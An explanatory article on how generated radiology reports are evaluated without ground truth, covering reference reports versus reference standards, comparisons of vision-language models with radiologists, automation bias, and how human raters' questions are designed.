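# Evaluating generated radiology reports and medical images without ground truth: human ratings and language-model judges

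## Why a correct report can differ from the reference report

A radiology report is the document in which a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, records what an X-ray or scan shows and what it probably means for the patient. Generative AI models can now write all or part of such a report, and the people who build, buy and regulate these models need a way to judge the results. They usually score how closely the generated report matches the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same images. But two reports on the same image can differ a good deal and both be correct, while a report that differs from the reference by a single word can be wrong, for example if it says "left" instead of "right".

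### What a report contains and which parts models write

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* describes a report format that opens with the patient's details, the type of examination and the relevant clinical information. The radiologist later describes what is visible on the image in the findings and gives a short conclusion in the impression. The impression should give a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of candidate causes) where appropriate, and any further tests that would help clarify the diagnosis. In the sample CT report in *All About Your Radiology Report*, a patient guide on RadiologyInfo.org, the findings mention small spots in both kidneys that are probably harmless cysts. The impression briefly repeats this and adds that they need no further work-up. It also states that nothing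 on the CT explains the patient's abdominal pain, which was the reason for the scan.

The main reader of a radiology report is the clinician who ordered the examination. Many patients can now read it online immediately, sometimes before their clinician does, but most radiologists still write in medical terms for other professionals. A radiologist who reads the patient's next scan may also consult the report for comparison.

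Two kinds of model generate radiology reports. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4 and its successors, takes text as input and produces text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one part of the network turns the image into numerical features and another part produces the report piece by piece, computing each piece from those features and the text generated so far.

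A VLM can draft a whole report directly from a chest X-ray. In June, Palmer (2026) wrote in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any of the drafting tools then in development, although radiology practices were already using some of them in research studies. A text-only LLM can do the smaller job of writing an impression from findings that a radiologist has already dictated. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reported that the FDA's guidance of 6 January 2026 opened a way for software that summarises a radiologist's findings to avoid regulation as a medical device, while software that analyses the image was still regulated as one. (The FDA replaced that version with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January.) Models also rewrite finished reports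 for patients. Slides on the US National Academies website list translation to the reader's level of education among the uses of LLMs in radiology.

A report drafted from an X-ray has to be faithful to the image, an impression to the findings, and a simplified report to the original. Most of the research is on drafts from chest X-rays, where the text can differ most from the truth.

### Why free text has no answer key

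Earlier radiology AI mostly answered narrow questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. To test a classifier for this, radiologists label a set of X-rays in advance, and each yes-or-no answer either matches its label or does not. Researchers then calculate sensitivity, the share of patients with a pneumothorax in whom the model detects it, and specificity, the share of patients without one whom the model correctly clears. The labels may contain mistakes, but anyone who scores the same answers against them gets the same result.

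A draft report could mention any of thousands of findings. Louis Blankemeier, whose company Cognita develops a drafting model, told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. With so many possible findings, a model also needs a higher specificity for each. A specificity of 99.9% would be excellent in a detector for a single disease, but a drafting tool with that specificity for each of 1,000 different abnormalities would be tiresome to use. On a normal image, it would produce 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm on average. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of normal images would get at least one.

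A finding in a report has a location, a size or severity, a degree of certainty and often a change since the last examination, and a draft can get some of these right and others wrong. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, add that the desirable content varies with the setting, since an emergency department needs a different report from a clinic that does check-ups, and with regional customs. An evaluator can reduce each report to labels and score those, but the labels lose much of this detail. For example, fluid on the left and fluid on the right both get the label "pleural effusion: present".

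### Where the differences come from

Evaluators who compare a generated report with a reference look mainly for false findings and omissions. A false finding is an abnormality that the report states but that is absent from the image or the reference. An omission is an abnormality that is present in the image or the reference but missing from the report. These definitions are ambiguous when the image and the reference disagree. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a scoring method for chest X-ray reports, defines both errors by the reference alone, so they can be counted without looking at the image. Whether an error counted this way is a real one depends on why the report differs from the reference.

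A correct report may differ from the reference report only in wording. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a radiologist to classify the ways reports vary while the clinical interpretation stays the same. For example, "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged cardiac silhouette" both mean that the heart looks too big. Similarly, "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." can become "Pleural spaces are clear." Any method that looks for matching terms will have trouble with that pair, because the second version names neither of the conditions it rules out. Layout varies as well. Some radiologists write under a heading for each organ and others in continuous prose, and the same remark may appear in the findings or in the impression. An evaluator who compares only the findings sections will record a remark as missing when it is in the impression.

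Radiologists also make different choices about what to mention. Some list every normal structure they checked, while others report only the abnormalities that matter. One may write that the tip of a breathing tube lies 6.2 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, while another writes that the tube is well placed. These differences make omissions hard to interpret. According to *All About Your Radiology Report*, when a report does not discuss a part of the body that the examination covered, the radiologist has usually looked and found no problem there. Baharoon and colleagues therefore leave normal findings out of the score and give no weight to harmless changes, such as a worn spine in an older patient, which radiologists mention or skip according to taste. It is harder to handle a draft that goes into more detail than the reference because, as Jeong and colleagues point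 out, the reference cannot be used to verify the extra detail.

In all these cases the two radiologists agree about the patient, but they may disagree when an image is ambiguous. An X-ray flattens a three-dimensional chest into one picture, and the same shadow can have several causes. One of the sample reports in *Reporting Practice Matters* describes a hazy patch in the right lung that may be aspiration (inhaled food or liquid), fluid around the lung, or bleeding. Another radiologist might reasonably choose one of the three. The two reports would then differ in substance, since "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" express different degrees of belief and may lead to different treatment. For one of their data sets, Tanno and colleagues used labels from five radiologists per image, both as a majority vote and as an average that keeps the disagreement visible. If three of the five see an enlarged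 heart, the majority vote is yes and the average is 0.6.

Some of what a radiologist writes is not in the image. The referring clinician supplies symptoms and history, and the American College of Radiology expects a comparison with earlier examinations when these are relevant and available. A reference report may therefore state that a pneumothorax has shrunk slightly since yesterday, but a model that receives only today's X-ray cannot detect this change. The models that Jeong and colleagues compared received the current examination and its context, but no earlier images. Harrison.ai's drafting software does analyse earlier images, along with the patient's history, previous reports and the current image, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

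The missing information can lower a report's score. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reprints the six error categories of GREEN, a method in which an LLM counts the errors in a report. Four cover false findings, missing findings, wrong location and wrong severity. The other two are mentioning a comparison that the reference lacks and omitting a comparison that describes a change since an earlier study. A model without access to earlier scans can avoid the omission only by guessing. It seems fair to count the omission against the report, because the clinician loses information, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence that the model interprets images poorly.

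Finally, the reference may be wrong. Tanno and colleagues observe that heavy workloads contribute to avoidable errors, and they had other radiologists check the original reports as well as the generated ones. The American College of Radiology provides for significant discrepancies found after a radiologist has submitted the final report. If the reference misses an abnormality that the draft correctly describes, comparing the texts counts that description as a false finding. If the reference describes something that is not there, a correct draft appears to omit a finding. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that if both reports miss the same abnormality, neither text contains evidence that anything is missing.

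### One reference and three generated reports

For example, a 75-year-old patient has a chest X-ray. A radiologist writes the reference report, and three models each generate their own report.

| Report | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | "Moderate right pleural effusion. Aortic calcification. No pneumothorax." |
| A | "Pleural fluid on the right, moderate in amount." |
| B | "Moderate left pleural effusion. Aortic calcification. No pneumothorax." |
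| C | "Moderate right pleural effusion. Aortic calcification. No pneumothorax. 8 mm nodule in the left upper lobe." |

A pleural effusion is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall, where air collects in a pneumothorax. The X-ray does show fluid on the right. Aortic calcification is calcium in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. A nodule is a small, roughly round spot in the lung. Many are harmless, and some are early cancers. The left upper lobe is the upper of the two parts of the left lung.

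Report A is correct but worded differently from the reference. It gives the same condition, side and amount, although only three of its eight words ("pleural", "right" and "moderate") occur in the reference. It leaves out the reference's other two statements, which does no harm for this patient. Baharoon and colleagues class aortic calcification at age 75 as an expected, benign change with a weight of zero; at 25 the same finding might call for action. "No pneumothorax" is a normal finding, and a clinician would usually assume it if the report didn't mention pneumothorax. The clinician here didn't ask specifically about pneumothorax, which can need urgent treatment. If they had, the omission would matter, because a report should answer the question that came with the request.

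Report B shares seven of its eight words with the reference, but it is dangerous because a clinician who relied on it to drain the moderate effusion would start on the wrong side of the chest. Mistaking one lung for the other is a clinically significant error, meaning one that could change how the patient is treated, while confusing neighbouring positions in the same lobe usually is not.

Report C repeats the reference word for word and adds a sentence reporting a lung nodule. If there is no nodule, the added sentence is a false finding, and the patient may face a needless follow-up scan and some weeks of worry. If there is a nodule, the radiologist who wrote the reference missed it, and C is the best of the four reports. Neither a person nor a program can determine which is true by comparing the texts alone.

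### Reference report and reference standard

To find out whether the nodule is real, someone has to look at the X-ray again or at a better image. The reference standard is whatever the evaluator accepts as the truth. It may be the consensus of a panel of radiologists, or a CT scan, which shows the chest in thin slices and can reveal a nodule that an X-ray leaves in doubt. For instance, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, chose emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT on the same day. A reference report is only the text that one radiologist wrote during routine work. Researchers often use it as the reference standard because it already exists and adds no extra cost, but report C then loses marks whether or not the nodule is real. In clinical use, there is no reference report when the model produces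 its draft, because the radiologist's report is what the model is supposed to draft.

An evaluator must therefore decide what to accept as the truth, which qualities to grade (commonly completeness, correctness and conciseness), and whether to use clinicians or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). The evaluator must also decide how to test whether those graders can be trusted and how to estimate the model's quality from their imperfect grades.

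## Choosing what to check the output against

The original report is the easiest thing to check the output against, but it is sometimes wrong. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), which used X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, radiologists flagged critical errors in the original reports as well as in the generated ones.

A second radiologist can read the image without seeing either report. If that reader also sees the nodule in report C, the reference probably missed it. But one extra opinion is weak evidence. The three radiologists in the Mayo study agreed moderately well on how bad a report was, but they seldom objected to the same sentence. Of the 369 corrections they wanted in the generated reports, 295 were requested by just one of the three. They agreed even less about the original reports, where only 15% of the corrections came from more than one reader.

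A panel evens out such differences, whether its members vote or discuss each case until they agree. But a panel helps only when most of its members would spot the finding. Suppose each of three radiologists, reading independently, has a 30% chance of missing a certain nodule. The majority misses it if all three do (0.3³ = 0.027) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189), a total of about 22%. If the nodule is so faint that each radiologist misses it 70% of the time, the majority misses it 78% of the time, which is worse than a single reader. A consensus also hides disagreement, so a draft that mentions "possible pneumonia" may lose marks for a doubt that half the panel shared.

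The evaluator needs a stronger test, such as a CT scan, to find what everyone missed on the X-ray. CT shows the patient's condition much more accurately, but a model that receives only an X-ray cannot report what the X-ray does not show. Doctors also order CT for only some patients, so the cases that have a scan to check against are not typical.

The evaluator can also learn what a shadow on the image was, in some cases, from a later biopsy or a second scan showing that a nodule has grown. This may take months, and the disease may change in the meantime. For example, fluid that appears on Thursday's scan may not have been there on Monday. Patients who recover at home often have no further scans, so follow-up mostly covers sicker patients.

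For some tasks the evaluator needs only the source text. When a model condenses a radiologist's findings into an impression, the findings should support every statement in the impression. If the findings include an 8 mm nodule and the impression does not, the evaluator can record an omission without opening the image. But if the radiologist dictated the wrong side, a faithful impression repeats the mistake and passes the check. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a proposed design for reporting software, recommends drafting impressions only from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that link back to evidence, which would reduce this risk.

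Raters can also grade a report against the image, with no reference report. They can then accept any correct wording and any reasonable choice of detail, though they cannot see more than the image shows, and reading the draft may influence what they notice. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), radiologists compared generated and human reports on the text alone and then again after viewing the ultrasound images. The text alone mostly shows a report's style. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, asked five radiologists to tell published reports from those of Janus-Pro-CXR, a small VLM, while ignoring accuracy, and the radiologists found this difficult. When they judged quality against the published reports, however, they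 gave the generated ones an average of 3.22 out of 5, and at least three of the five preferred the generated report in only 15.3% of cases.

### The Seoul study: radiologists' reports graded alongside the models'

Lim and colleagues, at Seoul National University Hospital, checked reports against both the X-ray and CT for the same patients. From 1,037 adults who had a chest X-ray and a CT in the emergency department, they kept 478 who had come with a fever, chills or respiratory symptoms and whose original reports were suitable. Five VLMs wrote a report on each X-ray without earlier images or clinical information: Google DeepMind's MedGemma, Microsoft Research's MAIRA-2, Harvard University's MedVersa, Alibaba's Lingshu and Soombit.ai's AIRead. The radiologist's original report was the sixth. Three thoracic radiologists each graded all six in random order and could see the X-ray but not who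 or what had written each report. Each source therefore received 478 × 3 = 1,434 ratings.

One of the four scales was RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to review each other's work. A grade of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means the report contains an understandable miss, and 3 means the miss is unacceptable. The letter "a" marks a disagreement as clinically insignificant and "b" marks it as significant, so 3b is the worst grade.

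Clinical acceptability combines accuracy with the amount of editing a report needs. A report scores 1 if errors about important abnormalities make it unacceptable, 2 if it needs major revision, 3 if it needs minor revision and 4 if a clinician could use it without changes. Language clarity runs from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent), and Lim and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as clear.

They defined a hallucination narrowly, as information that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier scan. When MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that one patient did not have, this counted as a false finding but not a hallucination, because a frontal X-ray can show a pneumothorax. When its report for another patient described a communication with the physician, that did count as a hallucination. The hallucination rates therefore leave out many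 statements that most people would call made up.

| Source | Median words | 3b | 2b or 3b | Acceptable as is or after minor revision | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
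| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

In about one rating in seven, a thoracic radiologist found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in a colleague's report, so these reports would have made a poor reference standard. AIRead had a lower rate of such misses than the radiologists, and the other four models had higher rates. Lingshu wrote some of the clearest reports but made the most serious misses, so readers cannot take clear writing as a sign of accuracy.

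For the comparison with CT, radiologists checked each scan for 15 abnormalities, and a language model called CheXGPT extracted the same abnormalities from the six reports. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, for four of the abnormalities. Lung opacity means a hazy or solid patch in the lung, as in pneumonia.

| Source | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion | Enlarged heart | Nodule or mass |
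|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 60.7% / 85.1% | 43.1% / 97.5% | 21.3% / 98.3% | 20.5% / 97.0% |
| AIRead | 77.8% / 70.6% | 68.3% / 92.0% | 86.7% / 77.9% | 36.6% / 87.4% |
| MedGemma | 76.7% / 47.5% | 71.8% / 75.0% | 73.3% / 81.1% | 26.8% / 82.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4% / 82.8% | 43.6% / 91.3% | 72.0% / 85.6% | 7.1% / 98.1% |
| MedVersa | 39.3% / 86.9% | 48.0% / 97.1% | 69.3% / 87.3% | 3.6% / 98.4% |
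| Lingshu | 16.3% / 89.1% | 21.3% / 90.2% | 86.7% / 61.5% | 0.9% / 99.5% |

AIRead's lead is less clear here. It reported 200 of the 257 lung opacities, while the radiologists reported 156, but it also reported an opacity in 65 of the 221 patients who had none, compared with 33 for the radiologists. That is 44 more correct findings and 32 more false ones. The tradeoff was better for pleural effusion, with 51 more correct findings and 15 more false ones.

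MedGemma reported a lung opacity in more than half of the patients without one, but its rate of significant misses on RADPEER was similar to the radiologists'. Lim and colleagues connect this to its tendency to list possibilities. When a large pneumothorax had clearly collapsed a lung, the model suggested a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. A reviewer looking for misses will find few in a report that mentions nearly everything, so evaluators using RADPEER should also count false findings.

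### How far the Seoul results carry

CT is a harsh standard for judging X-ray reports. None of the six sources reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs, and the radiologists reported none of the 59 cases of fluid around the heart. Sensitivity measured against CT therefore understates how well the sources read the X-rays. Comparing the sources with each other is fairer, since they all described the same images, but the result still depends on what each one included in its reports. An enlarged heart is usually easy to see on an X-ray, so the radiologists' sensitivity of 21% probably means that they often left it out of their five-word reports. A program that reads only the text cannot tell whether they left it out or failed to see it.

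The patients were also unusual in that all had symptoms and a CT on the same day, and only 16% of the CTs were normal. False findings would matter far more in a clinic that mostly X-rays healthy people. At the specificity in the table, AIRead would report a lung opacity in 294 of every 1,000 people without one. The figure for healthy people might well be lower, since many of the Seoul patients without an opacity had other diseases that could look like one.

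Removing the labels did not fully hide where the reports came from. A rater who sees six reports on one patient can easily guess that a Korean colleague did not write the 275-word one, and one of the three raters consistently gave MedGemma's lists lower marks for clarity. AIRead's reports were the closest in length to what the raters were used to. This may have helped AIRead on clarity and on acceptability, which takes editing into account, but brevity alone seems less likely to explain its fewer 3b grades.

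Residents wrote about three quarters of the original reports. Their inexperience does not explain AIRead's advantage, because raters gave residents' reports a 3b in 13.3% of ratings and board-certified radiologists' reports a 3b in 15.8%. But the board-certified radiologists were covering emergency shifts on top of their normal work during a nationwide junior doctors' strike, and may have made more mistakes than usual. On the other hand, some radiologists may have seen the CT before finalising the X-ray report, which could have made them look better than they were.

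One of the authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The three raters are also authors, and one of them ran the statistical analysis. The difference between 200 and 76 ratings of 3b is unlikely to be due to chance, but a team without ties to the company should repeat the comparison before a hospital relies on it. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a larger study of chest X-rays that was less favourable to AI. With 8,580 ratings for each source, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

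### Why a signed report is not independent of its draft

Once a hospital adopts a drafting model, its archive will include reports that radiologists wrote by correcting the model's text. Radiologists sign these reports, which look like any other reference report. But if a radiologist overlooks a nodule that the draft left out, neither text will mention it, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

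Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports and 100 contain a clinically significant error. If careful radiologists correct 80 of those, an evaluator who counts corrections will estimate an error rate of 8%. If hurried radiologists correct only 40, the estimate for the same model falls to 4%, even though the number of patients with a wrong final report rises from 20 to 60.

Psychologists call the pull of a starting point anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Aidoc, which develops drafting software, listed automation bias among the known risks of such tools in a June announcement carried by Imaging Technology News (2026). The bias can have a large effect. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product.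 When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points on X-rays where the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 points where it was right.

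These experiments used categories, marks or yes-or-no decisions rather than written drafts. A pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), did use drafts, some with deliberate errors, and found that accuracy stayed about the same. It compared only 30 reports written from a draft with 29 written from a normal template, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. How strongly written drafts anchor radiologists in daily work is still uncertain, but evaluators cannot assume there is no effect.

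Bai and colleagues' trial of Janus-Pro-CXR shows that a draft can change the final diagnosis. They randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists in three Chinese hospitals to write reports with or without the model's draft. One radiologist from each group reported on every one of the 296 patients. Experienced radiologists gave the assisted reports an average quality score of 4.36 out of 5 and the unassisted ones 4.12. The assisted group diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients and the unassisted group in 36.1%, a difference of about 48 patients.

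Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to change "possible bilateral bronchitis" to "bilateral bronchitis". That would be an improvement if the patients had bronchitis, but otherwise the radiologists would have anchored on a false finding. Determining which happened would require a CT or another independent test for the patients on whom the groups disagreed.

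The assisted reports also scored higher for agreement on a scale based on RADPEER, at 4.30 against 4.14, but this result is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues used published reports as their reference standard, and concede that these are not perfect. In the trial, a senior radiologist reviewed both junior reports before finalising the one for the patient. If the senior radiologist kept a sentence written by the model, it became part of the published report, and an assisted report containing the same sentence would automatically agree with the published report on that point.

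The unassisted reports avoid this problem. A hospital could copy that part of the trial by having a radiologist read a random sample of cases without the draft. It could also record which sentences came from a model, as *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* recommends, so that evaluators can exclude edited drafts from the reference reports.

### What edits, time and later discrepancies can show

Radiologists' corrections are still useful because each one points to a possible error. The amount of text they leave unchanged is much weaker evidence of quality. *KnowBench* (2026) reports that clinicians kept 97.99% of the content drafted by Knowtex's software, which writes clinical notes in 13 specialties, in more than a million signed notes. A mediocre model could match an excellent one on this measure if its users had stopped checking the drafts.

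The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) measures how much radiologists changed an impression with a similarity ratio, which is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both versions. In one example, a radiologist rephrased a sentence about hazy patches at the base of both lungs but kept the same list of possible causes, and the ratio was 0.82. Correcting "left" to "right" in report B from the earlier example changes one of eight words, which gives a ratio of 2 × 7 / 16 = 0.875, so correcting that dangerous error counts as a smaller change than the rewording.

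Someone therefore has to read the edits. For *RADAR* (2026), a collection of differences between preliminary and final reports, a radiologist judged whether each edit was right, how much it mattered clinically, and whether it was a correction, an addition or a clarification. Some edits are only a matter of taste. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), a senior radiologist commented that one pair of reports had consistent findings and differed only in the descriptors.

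Reporting time is easy to measure, and drafts seem to reduce it. In the Janus-Pro-CXR trial, radiologists with assistance averaged 121 seconds per report, and those without it averaged 148. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, found a 15.5% gain in efficiency over 11,980 X-ray readings in live care at Northwestern Medicine. In an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies cited larger gains from the company's own work, about 31% for X-rays and 20% for CT. But radiologists also save time when they check less, so a time saving counts in a model's favour only if accuracy doesn't fall. For this reason, Huang and colleagues also had radiologists rate the reports, and found no change in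 accuracy or in the quality of the text.

Another way to test accuracy is to have other radiologists review the signed reports for discrepancies. Aidoc released the results of such a review for its drafting tool, First Read, on 30 November 2026. The company calls the study preliminary and the tool investigational. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), which relays the announcement, independent specialists graded reports on more than 20,000 CTs and chest X-rays on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. They found discrepancies of likely clinical importance in 2.4% of CT reports written with the tool and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. Aidoc presents these differences as relative reductions of 45% and 31%, which amount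 to 2 fewer discrepancies per 100 CTs and 1.5 fewer per 100 X-rays.

The reviewers did not write the reports they graded, so they are better placed to notice an error that the radiologist carried over from the draft. Their grades apply to the radiologist and the tool together, so the unedited drafts could be much worse. The comparison also assumes that the cases and radiologists with First Read were similar to those without it. Bai and colleagues dealt with this in their trial by assigning radiologists at random and having both groups report on the same patients.

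The rates depend heavily on the setting. Aidoc's reviewers found important discrepancies in 4.8% of chest X-ray reports by unassisted radiologists, while the raters in Seoul found significant misses in 30.3%. The Seoul patients were sicker, and the scales were not identical. Reviewers may also differ in how readily they fault a colleague. A RADPEER rate is therefore informative only when compared with the same reviewers' rate on comparable cases.

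Few hospitals can have specialists review thousands of reports. Kottler described to Hall a method that needs less manual review, in which an LLM extracts the findings from each signed report and compares them with the AI's output. The comparison shows where the radiologist and the AI agree or differ, but not who is right. Clinicians then check a sample of both agreements and disagreements and extrapolate to the rest. The sample has to include agreements because they contain any errors the radiologist kept from the AI's draft.

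## Choosing the questions that human raters answer

If evaluators ask only whether a report is good, one radiologist may grade its accuracy and another its style. Evaluators therefore usually ask separate questions about several qualities, and the wording of those questions can determine which report gets the higher rating.

### Completeness, correctness and conciseness

In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) showed physicians two summaries of the same text and asked three questions. For completeness, they asked, "Which summary more completely captures important information?" For correctness, they asked which summary included less false information, and for conciseness, which included less unimportant information.

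Van Veen and colleagues link completeness to recall, the share of the source's important information that the summary keeps, and correctness to precision, the share of the summary's statements that are true. Report C in the earlier example makes four statements. If the nodule does not exist, three of them are true, so the precision is 3/4. It repeats all three statements in the reference, so its recall is 3/3.

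Recall depends on which of the reference's statements count as important. If all three count equally, report A has a recall of 1/3 and report B has 2/3, so B looks more complete even though it puts the fluid on the wrong side and A gets it right. If only the effusion matters for this patient, A's recall is 1 and B's is 0. Each rater has to decide which statements matter when answering the question on completeness, so two raters who see the same effusion and calcification may still disagree about how complete report A is.

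Correctness matches precision only loosely, because raters judge the amount of false information, while precision is a proportion. A report with one false statement out of ten has a precision of 0.9, and a report with one out of two has a precision of 0.5, but a rater could fairly say that both contain equally little false information.

Conciseness has to be a separate criterion because ratings of completeness and correctness don't penalise true statements that nobody needs. A 275-word report like MedGemma's in the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues could score well on both and still make the clinician search for the one sentence that matters.

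### GPT-4 and medical experts in 2023

Van Veen and colleagues put these questions to ten physicians in a study of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. GPT-4 wrote impressions from radiology findings, shortened patients' questions and turned hospital progress notes into lists of problems. Its prompt included examples of similar texts with their summaries. Doctors in routine care or a committee of experts wrote the competing summaries.

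Five radiologists judged the impressions, and five hospital physicians judged the other two tasks. For each task, all five physicians saw the same 100 inputs, each with a pair of summaries in random order, without knowing which summary was the model's. They answered on a five-point scale from a clear preference for one summary to a clear preference for the other, with "equal" in the middle.

The physicians rated the summaries as equivalent in 45% of cases, preferred the model's in 36% and preferred the expert's in 19%. They therefore rated the model's summary at least as good as the expert's in 81% of cases, but they also rated the expert's at least as good as the model's in 64%.

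Physicians found the model's summaries more complete than the experts' in all three tasks, although they were hardly longer. They also found them more concise overall and in every task except radiology. Van Veen and colleagues suggest that the radiology prompt caused this exception, because it asked for an impression "with minimal text", while the prompt for patients' questions set a limit of 15 words.

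Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies of this kind and doubt that the experiment supports the title of Van Veen and colleagues' paper. The design gives some reasons for doubt. All ten physicians were also authors. The radiologists who wrote the original impressions sometimes compared the scan with an earlier one or recommended further tests. Van Veen and colleagues told the raters to disregard such phrases because the model had no access to earlier scans, so the comparison ignored part of what makes an impression useful.

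Van Veen and colleagues also counted three kinds of fabricated information.

| Kind of fabrication | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changing a fact so that it becomes wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Inventing information that the input does not support | 5% | 12% |

In one example of the first kind, a patient wrote about "diabetes and neuropathy" and the expert's summary changed this to diabetic neuropathy, which is nerve damage caused by diabetes. In another case, a physician assumed that the model had invented a urinary tract infection, but the expert had invented it. Some of the experts' inventions may have been true, since a doctor who summarises a patient's notes during routine care often knows more than the notes contain.

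Such rates depend on the definition. Van Veen and colleagues counted anything that the input text did not support, a much broader definition than the Seoul study's. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

### Asking about harm

Van Veen and colleagues also asked about harm, because a summary that is only slightly less complete than another can be much more dangerous. They took 27 pairs of radiology summaries and 44 pairs of problem lists in which physicians had seen a difference in completeness or correctness. For each pair, they told the rater which summary was worse and asked what might happen if a clinic used it. The rater chose the extent of the possible harm (none; mild or moderate harm; severe harm or death) and its likelihood (low, medium or high).

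The experts' summaries scored 14% for likelihood of harm and 22% for extent of harm, and the model's scored 12% and 16%. These percentages cover all the samples, including those without a clear difference between the two summaries, which Van Veen and colleagues assumed to be harmless. That assumption is questionable, because both summaries may leave out the same dangerous finding. The answers are also guesses about hypothetical patients. Still, this was the only one of the 30 studies in Bednarczyk and colleagues' review that analysed risks to patient safety.

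### Grading one report at a time

A rater using an absolute scale grades each report by itself, as the radiologists in Seoul did for clinical acceptability. The grades can be too generous if the rater does not have to look for specific errors. In *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT explain three fictitious radiology reports as if to a child. They generated 15 explanations of each report, and 15 radiologists rated three explanations each.

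The radiologists first rated how strongly they agreed that the text was factually correct. At least three quarters of the answers were "agree" or "strongly agree". When then asked to highlight any incorrect passages, they did so in 23 of the 45 texts. At most 11 texts had received a rating below "agree", so in at least 12 texts a rater marked an error after agreeing that the text was correct.

Some of these errors were serious. In one text, ChatGPT turned a possible diagnosis of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, into a definite one. In another, it described a mass as small when the mass had almost doubled in size. The ratings for harm followed the same pattern. The median radiologist disagreed that the text would lead patients to harmful conclusions, but when asked for examples, radiologists listed some for 16 of the 45 texts.

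The first set of answers can still be honest, since a rater may reasonably agree that a text is correct on the whole and still find a bad sentence in it. But an evaluator who had asked only whether raters agreed that a text was correct would have learned very little about how often ChatGPT made mistakes.

### Choosing between two reports

In a paired comparison, the rater sees two reports on the same image and picks the better one. Tanno and colleagues used this format in 2023 for Flamingo-CXR, a VLM that Google adapted to chest X-rays. Sixteen radiologists in India judged 554 cases, 304 from a hospital in the United States and 250 from hospitals in India. For each case, two radiologists compared the generated report with the original while looking at the X-ray. They did not know which report was generated, and they could call the two equal.

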